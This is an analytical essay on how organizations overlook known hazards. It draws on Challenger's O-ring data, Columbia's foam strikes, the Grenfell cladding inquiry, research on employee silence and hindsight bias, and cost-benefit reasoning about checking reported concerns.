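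*What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes a study of NASA's files on anomalies in unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized the importance of the project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The files alone could not show whether staff were recognizing more near misses or more were happening, because the number of reports depends on both. The research paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, supports the finding with laboratory experiments.

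Some of the same researchers also studied airlines, which already collect a great deal of near-miss data. One of them, Peter Madsen, told Newswise that airlines might be overlooking near misses that people consider benign. He advised airlines to look for events that the industry once thought unacceptable but that people now accept because they happen so often.

### When is it reasonable to relax a limit?

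Engineers should revise their tolerances as data arrive, including a long record without accidents. Tinsley and colleagues argue that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Sandman thinks it is sometimes rational to be reassured by near misses. If the depot's staff know that one sticking gauge in 50 leads to a spill, every sticking gauge is a warning, and 20 of them bring about a one-in-three chance of at least one spill. If nobody knows the ratio, each harmless incident is evidence that spills are rare.

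The mathematics shows how weak this evidence can be. If each flight has a probability r of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the probability of n flights without a disaster is

(1 − r)^n

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Richard Feynman, working from past performance, put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights is 0.99^24, or about 79 percent, at Feynman's figure and almost 100 percent at NASA's. Although the two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, the safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under NASA's. Even at a risk of 1 in 10 per launch, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 8 percent.

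The burnt O-rings were much better evidence about the risk than the safe landings. NASA's managers said there was a safety factor of three because the gas had burnt the O-rings only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman, whom Allinson quotes, replied by imagining a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The depot's engineers made the same mistake when they added a margin to a gauge that should never have stuck.

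An outsider can look for several differences between learning and normalization in an organization's documents, without knowing how things turned out.

| What to check | Learning | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Engineers can explain the anomaly and predict the next result | Their explanation fits only the results they already have |
| The limit | They derive it from how the part fails, before the next result arrives | They set it a little beyond the worst result so far |
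| Reversal | They name a result that would end the tolerance, and act on it | They answer each breach with a higher limit or a waiver |
| The evidence | Tests that try to make the part fail | Survival in ordinary use |

The evidence that NASA had normalized damage to the booster seals seems mixed until 1985. Thiokol had worked out why its leak test was making the damage worse, and it had calculated a maximum depth of erosion. When erosion in a nozzle joint exceeded that maximum, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which was the right kind of response. But it then waived the constraint for the next six flights. Those waivers are the clearest sign of normalization, and a reviewer could have seen it at the time. Foam loss shows a sign of normalization as early as 1983, when managers closed the anomaly without finding out why the foam had come off.

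A tolerance that fails every check may still do no harm, so these differences show which decisions are badly supported but can't predict accidents. A limit based only on experience, such as Thiokol's 53°F minimum, can also be too strict.

### Mistake or choice?

Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find misconduct. The presidential commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine. She changed her mind while studying engineering documents and more than 9,000 pages of interviews at the National Archives, and later interviewed key people herself. She concluded that the commission had misread the decisions of NASA's managers because it did not understand the language they used. In her account, the managers and engineers mostly followed rules that failed to prevent the danger.

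She extends this explanation to the final night, when everyone followed the usual procedure in a situation it did not fit. The conference call linked 34 people in three places. Thiokol's engineers were hurrying to finish before the ground crew began fuelling the shuttle, and some wrote the recommendation before they had seen their colleagues' data. Some of the charts contradicted the 53°F limit. Marshall's managers had previously passed on advice not to launch, but never with such flawed data behind it. When the call resumed after Thiokol's private discussion, the people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

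Robert Allinson, who writes on management ethics, rejected this account in his review of Vaughan's 1996 book because he thought it treated responsible people as cogs in a machine. He distinguished the general danger of spaceflight from the danger of flying with a part known to be defective, which NASA could have avoided. He pointed out that NASA chose Thiokol's booster even though it had ranked last of four designs for engineering. Vaughan had written that top officials purposefully weakened the safety system, and he found this inconsistent with her description of the disaster as a mistake. NASA had also flown the crew without an escape system and without telling them about the O-rings, so they could not decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable.

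Allinson mainly criticized what happened the night before the launch, when four managers overruled the engineers who knew most about the seals. He saw nothing routine in that. He argued that the burden of proof always rests on whoever wants to put lives at risk, and rejected Vaughan's argument that it shifted to Thiokol's engineers because Thiokol had changed its position. He granted that the middle managers may have been within the rules when they kept the objections from their superiors, but he thought it monstrous to offer this as a justification, since those superiors testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known.

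The documents mostly support Vaughan for the years before 1986. NASA and Thiokol put the damage through formal reviews, and Thiokol itself called it acceptable. But the managers did not follow all the rules, because Lawrence Mulloy never told Level II about the launch constraint. Vaughan also explains the decisions by a shared belief that the second O-ring would back up the first. Many people sincerely believed this, but it was careless of them, because NASA's own Critical Items List had contradicted it since 1982.

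Allinson has the stronger case about the final night. NASA had never launched in such cold, so nobody could have come to see it as normal, and the contractor had formally advised against launching. Vaughan's evidence that people elsewhere were ready to cancel is also hard to reconcile with her claim, which Allinson quotes, that a different decision was unlikely. One engineer speaking up when Marshall asked for comments might have been enough to stop the launch. But much of Allinson's evidence, such as the choice of booster and the lack of an escape system, concerns decisions that other people made years earlier. They reflect NASA's priorities at the time and don't show that the managers on the call believed the launch was likely to fail.

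Part of the disagreement is about blame in general, which historical records can't settle. The managers may deserve blame for the launch even if NASA's culture made it likely. Allinson assumes instead that if an organization's influence explains a decision, the people who made it are excused. How much blame the managers deserve depends largely on how dangerous each of them thought the launch was that night. The only direct evidence of what they thought is testimony they gave after seven people had died, when they had a strong motive to present their judgement as reasonable.

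## Why do people who know of a hazard stay silent or choose not to know?

People who have normalized a hazard no longer see much danger in it. Others see the danger but do nothing about it. Some have little power and don't tell their superiors, while others have the power to act but disavow the hazard, carrying on as if nobody had told them. Encouraging staff to speak up can help when superiors don't know about a hazard, but managers who disavow one have usually heard of it already.

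### Silence from below

In *Organizational silence*, the management researchers Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about problems. In their account, employees watch what happens to a colleague who complains, talk about it, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. The belief can then spread from one subject to many. *Sounds of Silence*, NYU Stern's summary of their work, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

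Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. The fear they mentioned most often was being labeled, for example as a "troublemaker" (30 percent). Next came damage to relationships they depended on (27.5 percent), the feeling that speaking up would change nothing (25 percent), and punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5 percent). About a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. Rodney Rocha's silences during Columbia's last flight fit two of these reasons, because he did not want to jump the chain of command and thought the managers had already decided.

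A rule against retaliation would remove only some of the reasons for silence. A company can forbid managers to dismiss people who report hazards, but it can't easily stop colleagues from thinking of them as complainers.

Milliken and her co-authors compare the decision to speak up to weighing expected gains against losses. Suppose an operator at the imaginary petrol depot thinks a complaint has a 10 percent chance of getting the high-level switch repaired, and the repair is worth 100 points to him. His expected gain is 10 points, so if he expects complaining to lose him 20 points of goodwill on the night shift, he keeps quiet. He would speak up if he thought the chance of a repair was 30 percent, or if he expected to lose only 5 points. The researchers add that fear can distort this calculation, because frightened people more easily recall cases that went badly.

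The study is better evidence about the reasons for silence than about how common it is. The participants volunteered after hearing what the study was about, and the 85 percent includes anyone who had kept quiet even once in their career. The issues they most often avoided were the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent) and problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). None of the eight main categories was physical safety. People may report a petrol leak more readily than a colleague's poor performance, or less readily if the colleague caused the leak.

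Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that others at work knew of the issue and also felt unable to raise it. The sampling formula for hazard workshops gives a 94 percent chance that a hazard known to all eight members will come up, but it assumes that each member decides independently whether to speak, and this finding weakens that assumption. If all eight saw what happened to the last person who complained, they may all speak or all keep quiet together. In that extreme case the chance falls to 30 percent, which is the chance that a given member would speak.

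Even a manager who never punishes anyone may hear a softened version of bad news. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named the "mum effect", people's reluctance to pass on bad news because delivering it is uncomfortable. As Milliken and colleagues recount, later studies found that subordinates also play down negative information when they report to superiors. Ambitious employees and those who distrust their supervisor seem to do this most, although the evidence is inconsistent.

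A key reason people stay silent is that they feel they have little power compared with others at work, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), which announced a study by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. The researchers ran a laboratory experiment and surveyed healthcare workers and employees in a wide range of industries. The experiment is important because surveys alone can't show whether feeling powerless makes people silent or keeping silent makes them feel powerless.

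### Acting as if one did not know

Disavowal means knowing something while acting, and speaking officially, as if one did not. Slavoj Žižek's essay in the London Review of Books calls disavowed practices the "flipside of public morality", which suggests that an official rule and its secret violation can depend on each other. The depot's manual forbids anyone to disable the high-level switch, but deliveries finish on time because the night shift disables it, and the manager benefits from both the rule and the violation. More information may not help. In Žižek's account of Abu Ghraib, the authorities ignored the Red Cross's reports and admitted the abuse only when the media exposed it.

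Disavowal fits an institution less well than a person, because psychoanalysis describes a single mind that both knows and does not know, whereas an institution consists of many people who know different things. If one officer reads a report and another later acts surprised, structural secrecy may explain the surprise better than disavowal does. A claim of disavowal is also hard to refute, because a believer can treat an official's denial as another symptom. The claim would be easier to test if it concerned a named person, with evidence that this person received the information and later did or said something that ignored it.

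Steve Rayner started from institutions, so it is easier to look for his version of the idea in documents. He named four strategies that institutions use, often implicitly, to keep out uncomfortable knowledge:

- Denial is refusing to acknowledge the information, even when somebody presents it. The authorities who ignored the Red Cross reports are an example.
- Dismissal is acknowledging the information but rejecting it as faulty or irrelevant. The analysts at Toulouse did this with the earlier detonations of ammonium nitrate.
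- Diversion is starting an activity that draws attention away from the problem. The Breakthrough Journal gives an example that fits. Early in 2020 the United States announced that it would screen arrivals from China for COVID-19, although no test for the virus existed. The editors doubted that the people who asked travellers whether they felt well believed this would stop the virus.
- Displacement is managing a record or model of the problem instead of the problem itself. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", which tidied up the log but left the hot duct close to the fuel pipes.

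Rayner's strategies describe what an institution did with the information, so a case can fit one of them even if the people involved acted in good faith. Toulouse's analysts could point to almost fifty years without a major explosion, and American officials may have thought that weak screening was better than none.

### Choosing not to find out

People can also avoid finding out about a problem. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) study people who try not to know something that their role gives them reason to find out. For example, a school principal may doubt that some of the teachers are doing their jobs properly but avoid visiting their classrooms. In one school the paper describes, a new principal simply started visiting.

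The researchers separate how strongly a person wants to remain ignorant from how difficult it would be to find out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, an inexperienced trader might have struggled to work out what was wrong with complex housing securities. A senior partner at the same bank could have found out easily, but might have had a stronger motive not to. Explaining the securities would have helped the trader more than the partner. The researchers name several influences on people's willingness to know, including professional norms, the organization's culture, personal motives and access to information. They draw on earlier studies and their own experience of organizations, so their work clarifies the concept of wilful ignorance but can't show how common it is. They also exclude clear cases of fraud and deception.

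The definition of an unknown known can miss hazards that people chose not to know about, because it requires that somebody stated the hazard. A manager who never visits the depot at night may prevent anyone from writing it down. The hazard qualifies if an operator has mentioned the switch in an e-mail, but not if everyone has been careful to leave it unstated, however many people suspected it.

The law can give people a reason not to record a hazard. Once it is recorded, a company has to act on it or be able to explain why it did not, and an injured person's lawyer can use the record to show that the company knew. People sometimes avoid words that would bring a duty to act, as when NASA's managers declined to class the foam loss of October 2002 as an In-Flight Anomaly and General Motors left "stall" out of its bulletin to dealers. But the law also gives companies a reason to look for hazards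 and record them, because a court may hold a company responsible for what it ought to have known, and a record of sensible precautions is then a good defence.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread over the outside mainly because of the building's cladding panels, which each had a three-millimetre sheet of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. A French subsidiary of the American company Arconic made the panels. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame, or have them folded into shallow trays called cassettes and hang these on rails, as they did at Grenfell Tower.

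British officials had information about this type of panel long before the fire. Civil Service World's *Grenfell Inquiry* describes a 2001 test by the Building Research Establishment in which flames reached 20 metres after five minutes and staff stopped early because continuing was too dangerous. In September 2002, a report to officials on 14 cladding tests called the panels "one of the worst-performing products". According to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower*, the results did not become public until the BBC revealed them. The warning reached the government, but these accounts don't explain why the government didn't make it public.

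Arconic had its own test results, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report covers in *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). In December 2004 the CSTB, France's national testing organization for construction, tested the riveted and cassette versions of Arconic's panels. The riveted version achieved Class B, which Arconic's technical manager, Claude Wehrle, later gave as the minimum for a facade in Europe. The CSTB stopped the test of the cassette version after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. The CSTB reported that the result could not support a classification but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire.

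Wehrle said that he and his colleagues treated the cassette result as a fluke because cassettes had fewer exposed edges than riveted panels. It was reasonable to doubt a single test, but they could have settled the question by repeating it, and Arconic did not do so until 2011. If they really thought the result was a fluke, this was wilful ignorance. The Inquiry did not believe that they continued to think so. In March 2010, before the second test, Wehrle told colleagues that cassettes did not meet Class B and that they had to keep this "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!". A senior executive replied that he shouldn't even have mentioned it. The CSTB had to stop the cassette tests in 2011 and 2013 too, and both times the cassettes could get no better than Class E.

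Arconic concealed the 2004 result from people who needed it. Designers in Britain relied on certificates from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, and Arconic's contract required it to give the BBA all its test data. When the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel in May 2007, Wehrle sent the result for the riveted version, which he called "the fire reaction certificate", and did not mention the cassette result. The BBA's January 2008 certificate covered both versions without distinguishing between them. In July 2010 Wehrle wrote to a customer that cassettes protected the plastic core better than rivets did. Claude Schmidt, the president of Arconic's French subsidiary, accepted at the Inquiry that this was a lie.

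The BBA was also inattentive. The classification report for the riveted panels stated that it applied only to that version, yet the BBA never asked separately about cassettes before writing a certificate that covered them. It assessed the panel as it left the factory, although it could not be installed in that state. From October 2013 the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times asking for new information, got no proper answer, and left the certificate in circulation.

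Some of Arconic's own staff warned it about the hazard, so silence inside the company was not the main problem. In 2007 a consultant, Fred-Roderick Pohl, asked an audience in Oslo what a supplier's responsibility would be if a building with polyethylene panels burned and killed 60 or 70 people. Arconic's marketing manager reported the question to his company and recommended working out what it would cost to sell only fire-resistant panels. Arconic tried but failed to make these as cheap as the ordinary ones. Wehrle, who misled the BBA, repeatedly warned his own company. He circulated pictures of a burnt building in Romania in 2009, urged a move to fire-resistant panels in 2015, and wrote in January 2016 that it was time to stop offering polyethylene panels for construction. The company told its sales staff in France to offer only the fire-resistant version, but gave no such instruction for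 Britain.

The senior managers who read these warnings and kept selling the panels seem to have disavowed the hazard. Schmidt said the company had needed time to think about switching to fire-resistant panels. But some of them may simply have made a commercial calculation, with little pretence of not knowing. In July 2011 Wehrle noted that cassettes behaved badly in a fire, but that Arconic could "still work with" countries whose rules were less strict. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had followed a sustained and deliberate strategy of selling the panels in Britain using a claim it knew to be false.

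The danger was an unknown known for Arconic's managers only in the broad sense, since the knowledge stopped at the fifth step, when they weighed it. The BBA's analysis left the danger out altogether, which is a strict case, and there the knowledge stopped at the third step. Whether the BBA could have learned of the danger is debatable, because Arconic was hiding the test. But the wording of the riveted report gave the BBA a reason to ask, and an honest answer would have exposed the danger.

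### Evidence of motive

Each mechanism tends to leave traces that an investigator can look for, but the same traces may also have an innocent explanation.

| Mechanism | Traces in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from below | Private notes, unsent drafts or messages between colleagues mention the hazard, but reports to superiors do not | Each person thought that somebody else had reported it |
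| Disavowal | The same person acknowledges the hazard in one document and ignores it in another | New evidence changed that person's mind |
| Wilful ignorance | Someone voices a suspicion, a cheap check is available, and nobody makes it | Other work was more urgent |
| Fear of liability | People ask colleagues to telephone instead of writing, or remove words that would oblige them to act | The original wording was wrong |
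| Concealment | Insiders and outsiders receive different accounts of the same fact | The person misunderstood the outsider's question |
| Inattention | The document is on file, but nobody comments on it or follows it up | It looked irrelevant at the time |

Arconic's records contain several of these traces. When a customer pressed for a cassette certificate in July 2010, Wehrle wrote to a colleague that it was hard to put anything in writing because the company was "not clean". The inquiry could reconstruct much of the story because Arconic's staff wrote to each other so frankly. Investigators would find little at a company whose staff kept such things out of writing, so published cases probably understate how often people avoid making records.

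The Inquiry never questioned Wehrle in person because he and two others declined to give oral evidence. They cited a French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information for foreign legal proceedings. The French government did not think the law applied, but could not rule out prosecution. Arconic states that its subsidiary cooperated fully, but the Inquiry called the evidence it obtained from the company materially incomplete.

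The panel had to infer Wehrle's intentions from his e-mails and witness statement, and it did not always reach a conclusion. It could not tell whether he meant to mislead or thought the comparison fair when he sent the BBA a fire test of a plain aluminium sheet to support claims about the back of the polyethylene panel. It also found no explanation for why, in February 2014, he told Arconic's sales staff, but not the BBA, that all the polyethylene panels were now Class E.

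Deborah French, who sold the panels in Britain, read that message but did not pass it on to any of her customers. In April 2014 she sent the old certificate to Harley, the company due to install the cladding at Grenfell Tower. She told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that she had not connected the message with the certificate, but the inquiry panel did not believe her. She accepted that her failure to tell customers was not an oversight, but insisted that it was not deliberate either. The panel thought this curious, but disavowal, if it exists, would seem much like this to the person doing it.

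## Was the warning knowledge at the time, or only in hindsight?

The members of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry knew that 72 people had died when they read Deborah French's e-mails, so a message about fire classes stood out. French had read it more than three years before the fire. Anyone who studies accidents has the same hindsight. Perhaps Roger Boisjoly's memos and the old reports of vapour clouds look like knowledge only to people who already know which worry came true. If so, nobody could have picked out the "unknown knowns" in time.

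### Experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement. In his first experiment, several hundred students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so most of these students read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

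In one version, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and in every one, hearing of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing of an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant.

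Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, which is close to what an accident investigator does, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither error was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication catalogue, lists one success (a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants) and two failures, including a preregistered study from 2025. Fischhoff also acknowledged that some of the increase could be legitimate learning, since someone who hears of a Gurkha victory has learned something about Gurkhas.

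The first test for an unknown known is whether somebody stated the hazard before the decision. Hindsight bias doesn't affect that test when the warning is dated, as Boisjoly's was in July 1985. The second test, whether the analysts could have reached the statement, is more exposed to the bias. If the statement was buried, the answer depends on whether they had any reason to look there, which is a judgement of relevance like the one Fischhoff's students got wrong. Fischhoff also found that hindsight raised the estimated probability of the least likely outcomes by the largest proportion. His students' starting estimates ranged from 6 to 44 percent, and a shuttle launch is much less likely than that to end in disaster, so the distortion could be larger in an accident inquiry than in his classroom.

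### Signals, noise and false beliefs

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had made the argument about relevance in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which Fischhoff names in *Hindsight bias* as a strong influence on his experiments. She separated signals, the signs that point to a particular danger, from noise, which points elsewhere or nowhere, and wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". In late 1941 American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and expected Japan to attack somewhere. Much of the evidence pointed to Southeast Asia and some to the Soviet Union, while the army in Hawaii prepared mainly for sabotage.

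Fischhoff also quotes her conclusion that plans have to work without certainty. By that standard, the officers' failure to guess the target is excusable, but a defence of Hawaii that depended on somebody guessing it is not.

In other accidents there is no warning to find. Engineers can't test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they decide which conditions matter, and they can be wrong even after careful work. In *"737-Cabriolet"*, the sociologist John Downer (2011) calls these epistemic accidents, meaning accidents that arise from beliefs that people had good reason to hold but that proved false. In his main example, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about five metres of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the skin so that a crack would turn at reinforcing strips and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. But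 tiny cracks at many neighbouring rivets had joined up, and the tear ran straight past the strips.

An epistemic accident cannot be an unknown known, because nobody knew about the hazard beforehand. Downer's own example, the Aloha accident, doesn't fit this description well. Boeing had been sending airlines bulletins about the fuselage joints since 1972, and American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The Buncefield explosion is a clearer example, because no specialist's method would have predicted how violent it was.

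### How many other warnings were there?

An inquiry traces the one warning that came true, but judging the people who passed over it also requires knowing how many other warnings they had. Such counts are rare, but one exists for NASA's space shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle's Critical Items List tracked 5,396 hazards. NASA rated 4,222 of them Criticality 1 or 1R, meaning the failure could destroy the shuttle. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

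A manager who learned that the heat protection was on the list would have known little more than before, because NASA was flying about three-quarters of the most dangerous items on it under waivers. Anyone who says today that NASA waived the hazard that destroyed Columbia has to explain what should have made it stand out from the 3,232 other waived items.

Most of the 3,233 critical items described something that might break, but foam had repeatedly come off the left ramp, in breach of the shuttle's requirements. Foam should therefore be compared only with critical items that had repeatedly violated their own requirements in flight, and there must be far fewer than 3,233 of those. Nobody has published the number. NASA would have had trouble working it out, because foam strikes entered its problem database only if managers had classed them as In-Flight Anomalies, so the database understated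 the trend. The Board itself called foam a weak signal next to the main engines and boosters that managers watched most closely.

### Challenger's temperature data

The cold O-rings allow a closer test, because the figures survive and statisticians have reanalysed them. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers sent 13 charts to Marshall and Kennedy. Only one listed temperatures alongside damage to the rings. It gave the O-ring temperatures for two earlier flights, 53°F and 75°F, and on both flights gas had got past a primary ring (blow-by). It also gave figures for four test motors and the forecast for the morning.

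Simonoff's lecture notes (1999) give the temperature and the number of damaged field-joint rings for 23 of the 24 earlier flights, including the ones the engineers left out. The boosters from the other flight sank.

| Temperature | Flights with damaged rings | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The managers that night discussed only the seven flights with damage, and the link between temperature and damage is hard to see in those flights alone. The flights at 53°F and 75°F, for example, each had two damaged rings. The link becomes clear when the 16 undamaged flights, all of them warm, are included. If damage had occurred on seven of the 23 flights at random, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among them is about 1 in 250.

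The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known reanalysis in 1989. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to yes-or-no results. If p is the probability that a given ring suffers damage and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the curve for Simonoff's figures is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

This gives p = 0.14 at 60°F and 0.82 at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at Challenger's launch. A damaged ring usually still sealed, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated how often the damage would cause the whole joint to fail. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F and 2 percent or more at 60°F.

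These numbers are rough. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, and *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". The data are not quite settled either, since the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* found that two textbooks print different versions, perhaps because they count slightly different things.

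Hindsight also helped to single out temperature as the variable to study. By 1989 everyone knew to plot damage against temperature, but in 1985 the engineers also suspected the putty, the pressure of the leak test and stray lint. If they had tested ten unrelated factors, there would have been about a 4 percent chance that at least one showed a 1-in-250 pattern by luck alone. The temperature pattern would still have been worth following up, particularly since Thiokol's bench test had already shown that cold rings were slow to spring back. But NASA had little interest in statistical work. "Statistics don't count for anything", its former head of reliability told IEEE Spectrum for *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

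Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers in *Visual Explanations* (1997), arguing that they had the right theory but failed to show it. Their charts omitted the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. They also concentrated on blow-by instead of erosion, which was more common. This made the 75°F flight look like a counterexample, because it had blow-by but no erosion. With a proper scatterplot, Tufte wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

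In a reply that Boisjoly helped to write, Robison and colleagues (2002) objected that the engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with many other data that might explain the damage, but received none of it. He and his colleagues knew the calculated ring temperature for only two flights. Robison and colleagues also defended the choice of blow-by, because gas burns a ring away much faster when the ring has failed to seal. Blow-by differed between the two flights. At 53°F the grease behind the primary rings of two joints was black over 80 and 110 degrees of arc, while at 75°F it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees.

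Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. That seems doubtful, since the presidential commission had published calculated joint temperatures for the damaged flights and Simonoff's figures match them. But the distinction matters a great deal, because on the coldest flight before Challenger the rings were at 53°F, while the air at launch had warmed to 64°F after several freezing days. An engineer who had spent the evening looking up Florida weather reports would have plotted that flight, the worst one, at an ordinary temperature.

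Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the reply gives little attention to the weakness of the charts, but its main point is convincing. Tufte's confidence in the scatterplot is also hard to accept, because Thiokol's vice president of engineering had already recommended against launching and the managers still approved the launch.

The statistical relation between cold and leaks was known only in hindsight. Nobody had stated it before the launch, and the ring temperatures needed to establish it were missing for most flights. But Thiokol had stated in February 1985 that cold made a leak more likely, and had then tested rings to check. That claim was on record before the launch, though it was not proven. The test motors were evidence against it, because their rings had held at 47 to 50°F.

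### What a raised concern is worth

Suppose the staff of an oil company suspect 100,000 faults over several years, and 0.1 percent of the suspicions are correct, which makes 100 real faults. People report 80 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Managers then receive 80 reports of real faults and 4,995 reports of imaginary ones. The chance that a given report is right is

80 / (80 + 4,995) = 1.6 percent

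Managers will have to check about 63 reports for every fault they find. A manager who dismisses a report will be right more than 98% of the time, and will come to feel that experience justifies dismissing reports.

Whether to check depends on money as well as probability. If c is the cost of a check, P the chance that the report is right, and H the average harm that a manager could prevent by finding the fault, a check is worth paying for when

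c < P × H

If H is £1 million, any check that costs less than about £15,800 pays for itself, although it will nearly always find nothing. If the only check is to empty a tank and take it apart for £50,000, the company would spend about £3.2 million per fault found, so it should not follow up the reports.

Now suppose someone can photograph the part for £100. The photograph appears to show a fault in 90 percent of cases where there is one and in 10 percent of cases where there isn't. The company photographs everything and takes apart only what looks bad.

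| Method | Parts taken apart | Real faults found | Cost per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything apart | 5,075 | 80 | £3.2 million |
| Photograph first | About 570 | 72 | £0.4 million |

The photographs miss eight faults, but checking is now worth the money. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, an essay that draws on a risk analysis of the shuttle's heat tiles, treats choosing a warning threshold as this kind of problem, which can be solved by weighing costs.

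These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 1 percent of suspicions were correct instead of 0.1 percent, managers would need only about seven checks to find each fault. If a campaign led people to report 95 percent of real faults and 20 percent of false ones, the company would hear of 15 more real faults but receive about 20,000 reports instead of 5,000, so each report would deserve less attention.

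Managers could have checked Columbia for damage in orbit with little effort by having it photographed. The engineers' concern was also much better founded than most, because film showed foam hitting the wing. The managers' best defence is what they told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that they could have done nothing about the damage anyway. If that were true, pictures would have been useless. But the Board found that they had reached this belief without studying the question.

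Launching Challenger in warmer weather would have been a simple precaution, and it did not require anyone to settle who was right about the O-rings. George Hardy of Marshall later said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk for "a few hours of schedule", so by his own account the delay would have been short. Even if the managers had put the extra risk at only 1 percent, waiting would have made sense unless it did more harm than a 1 percent chance of losing the shuttle and its crew of seven. A program that waited for every worry would seldom fly, but this worry came as a formal recommendation from the contractor that had built the part, and a test supported it.

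### Concern, evidence and established knowledge

Much of the disagreement about hindsight comes from people using "they knew" to mean three different things. A concern is a suspicion that somebody has put into words. Evidence is an observation that is more likely if the hazard is real than if it isn't, such as an O-ring that stays flat in the cold. Established knowledge is a claim that has survived enough testing for specialists to rely on it.

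Buncefield's analysts left out established knowledge. Vapour from overfilled petrol tanks had exploded four times in the published record, so hindsight is a weak excuse for them. Boeing's ten-second test and the effect of cold on O-rings were evidence of danger. The damage to Columbia's wing was a concern, because there was good evidence that something had struck the wing but almost none that it had made a hole. Passing over a concern is a more ordinary failing, and the fair complaint is usually that people skipped an easy check, not that they ignored what they knew.

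A risk analysis should include all established knowledge relevant to the system. It should also include the evidence for and against a hazard, and analysts who set evidence aside should record why. This would add fewer entries than one might fear, because evidence takes work to produce.

Concerns are the difficult case. An analyst who enters every one as a hazard will end up with a list like NASA's 3,233 waivers, where a real warning is hard to find, but leaving them all out would have excluded most of what worried people about Columbia. It seems best to keep a concern only until someone has acted on it. The entry should name the person who raised it and the easiest check that could settle it. If the check finds something, the concern becomes evidence and moves into the analysis. If nobody thinks the check is worth doing, the entry should give the estimates of P and H behind that decision,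 so that a later reader can see whether a new observation changes either one.

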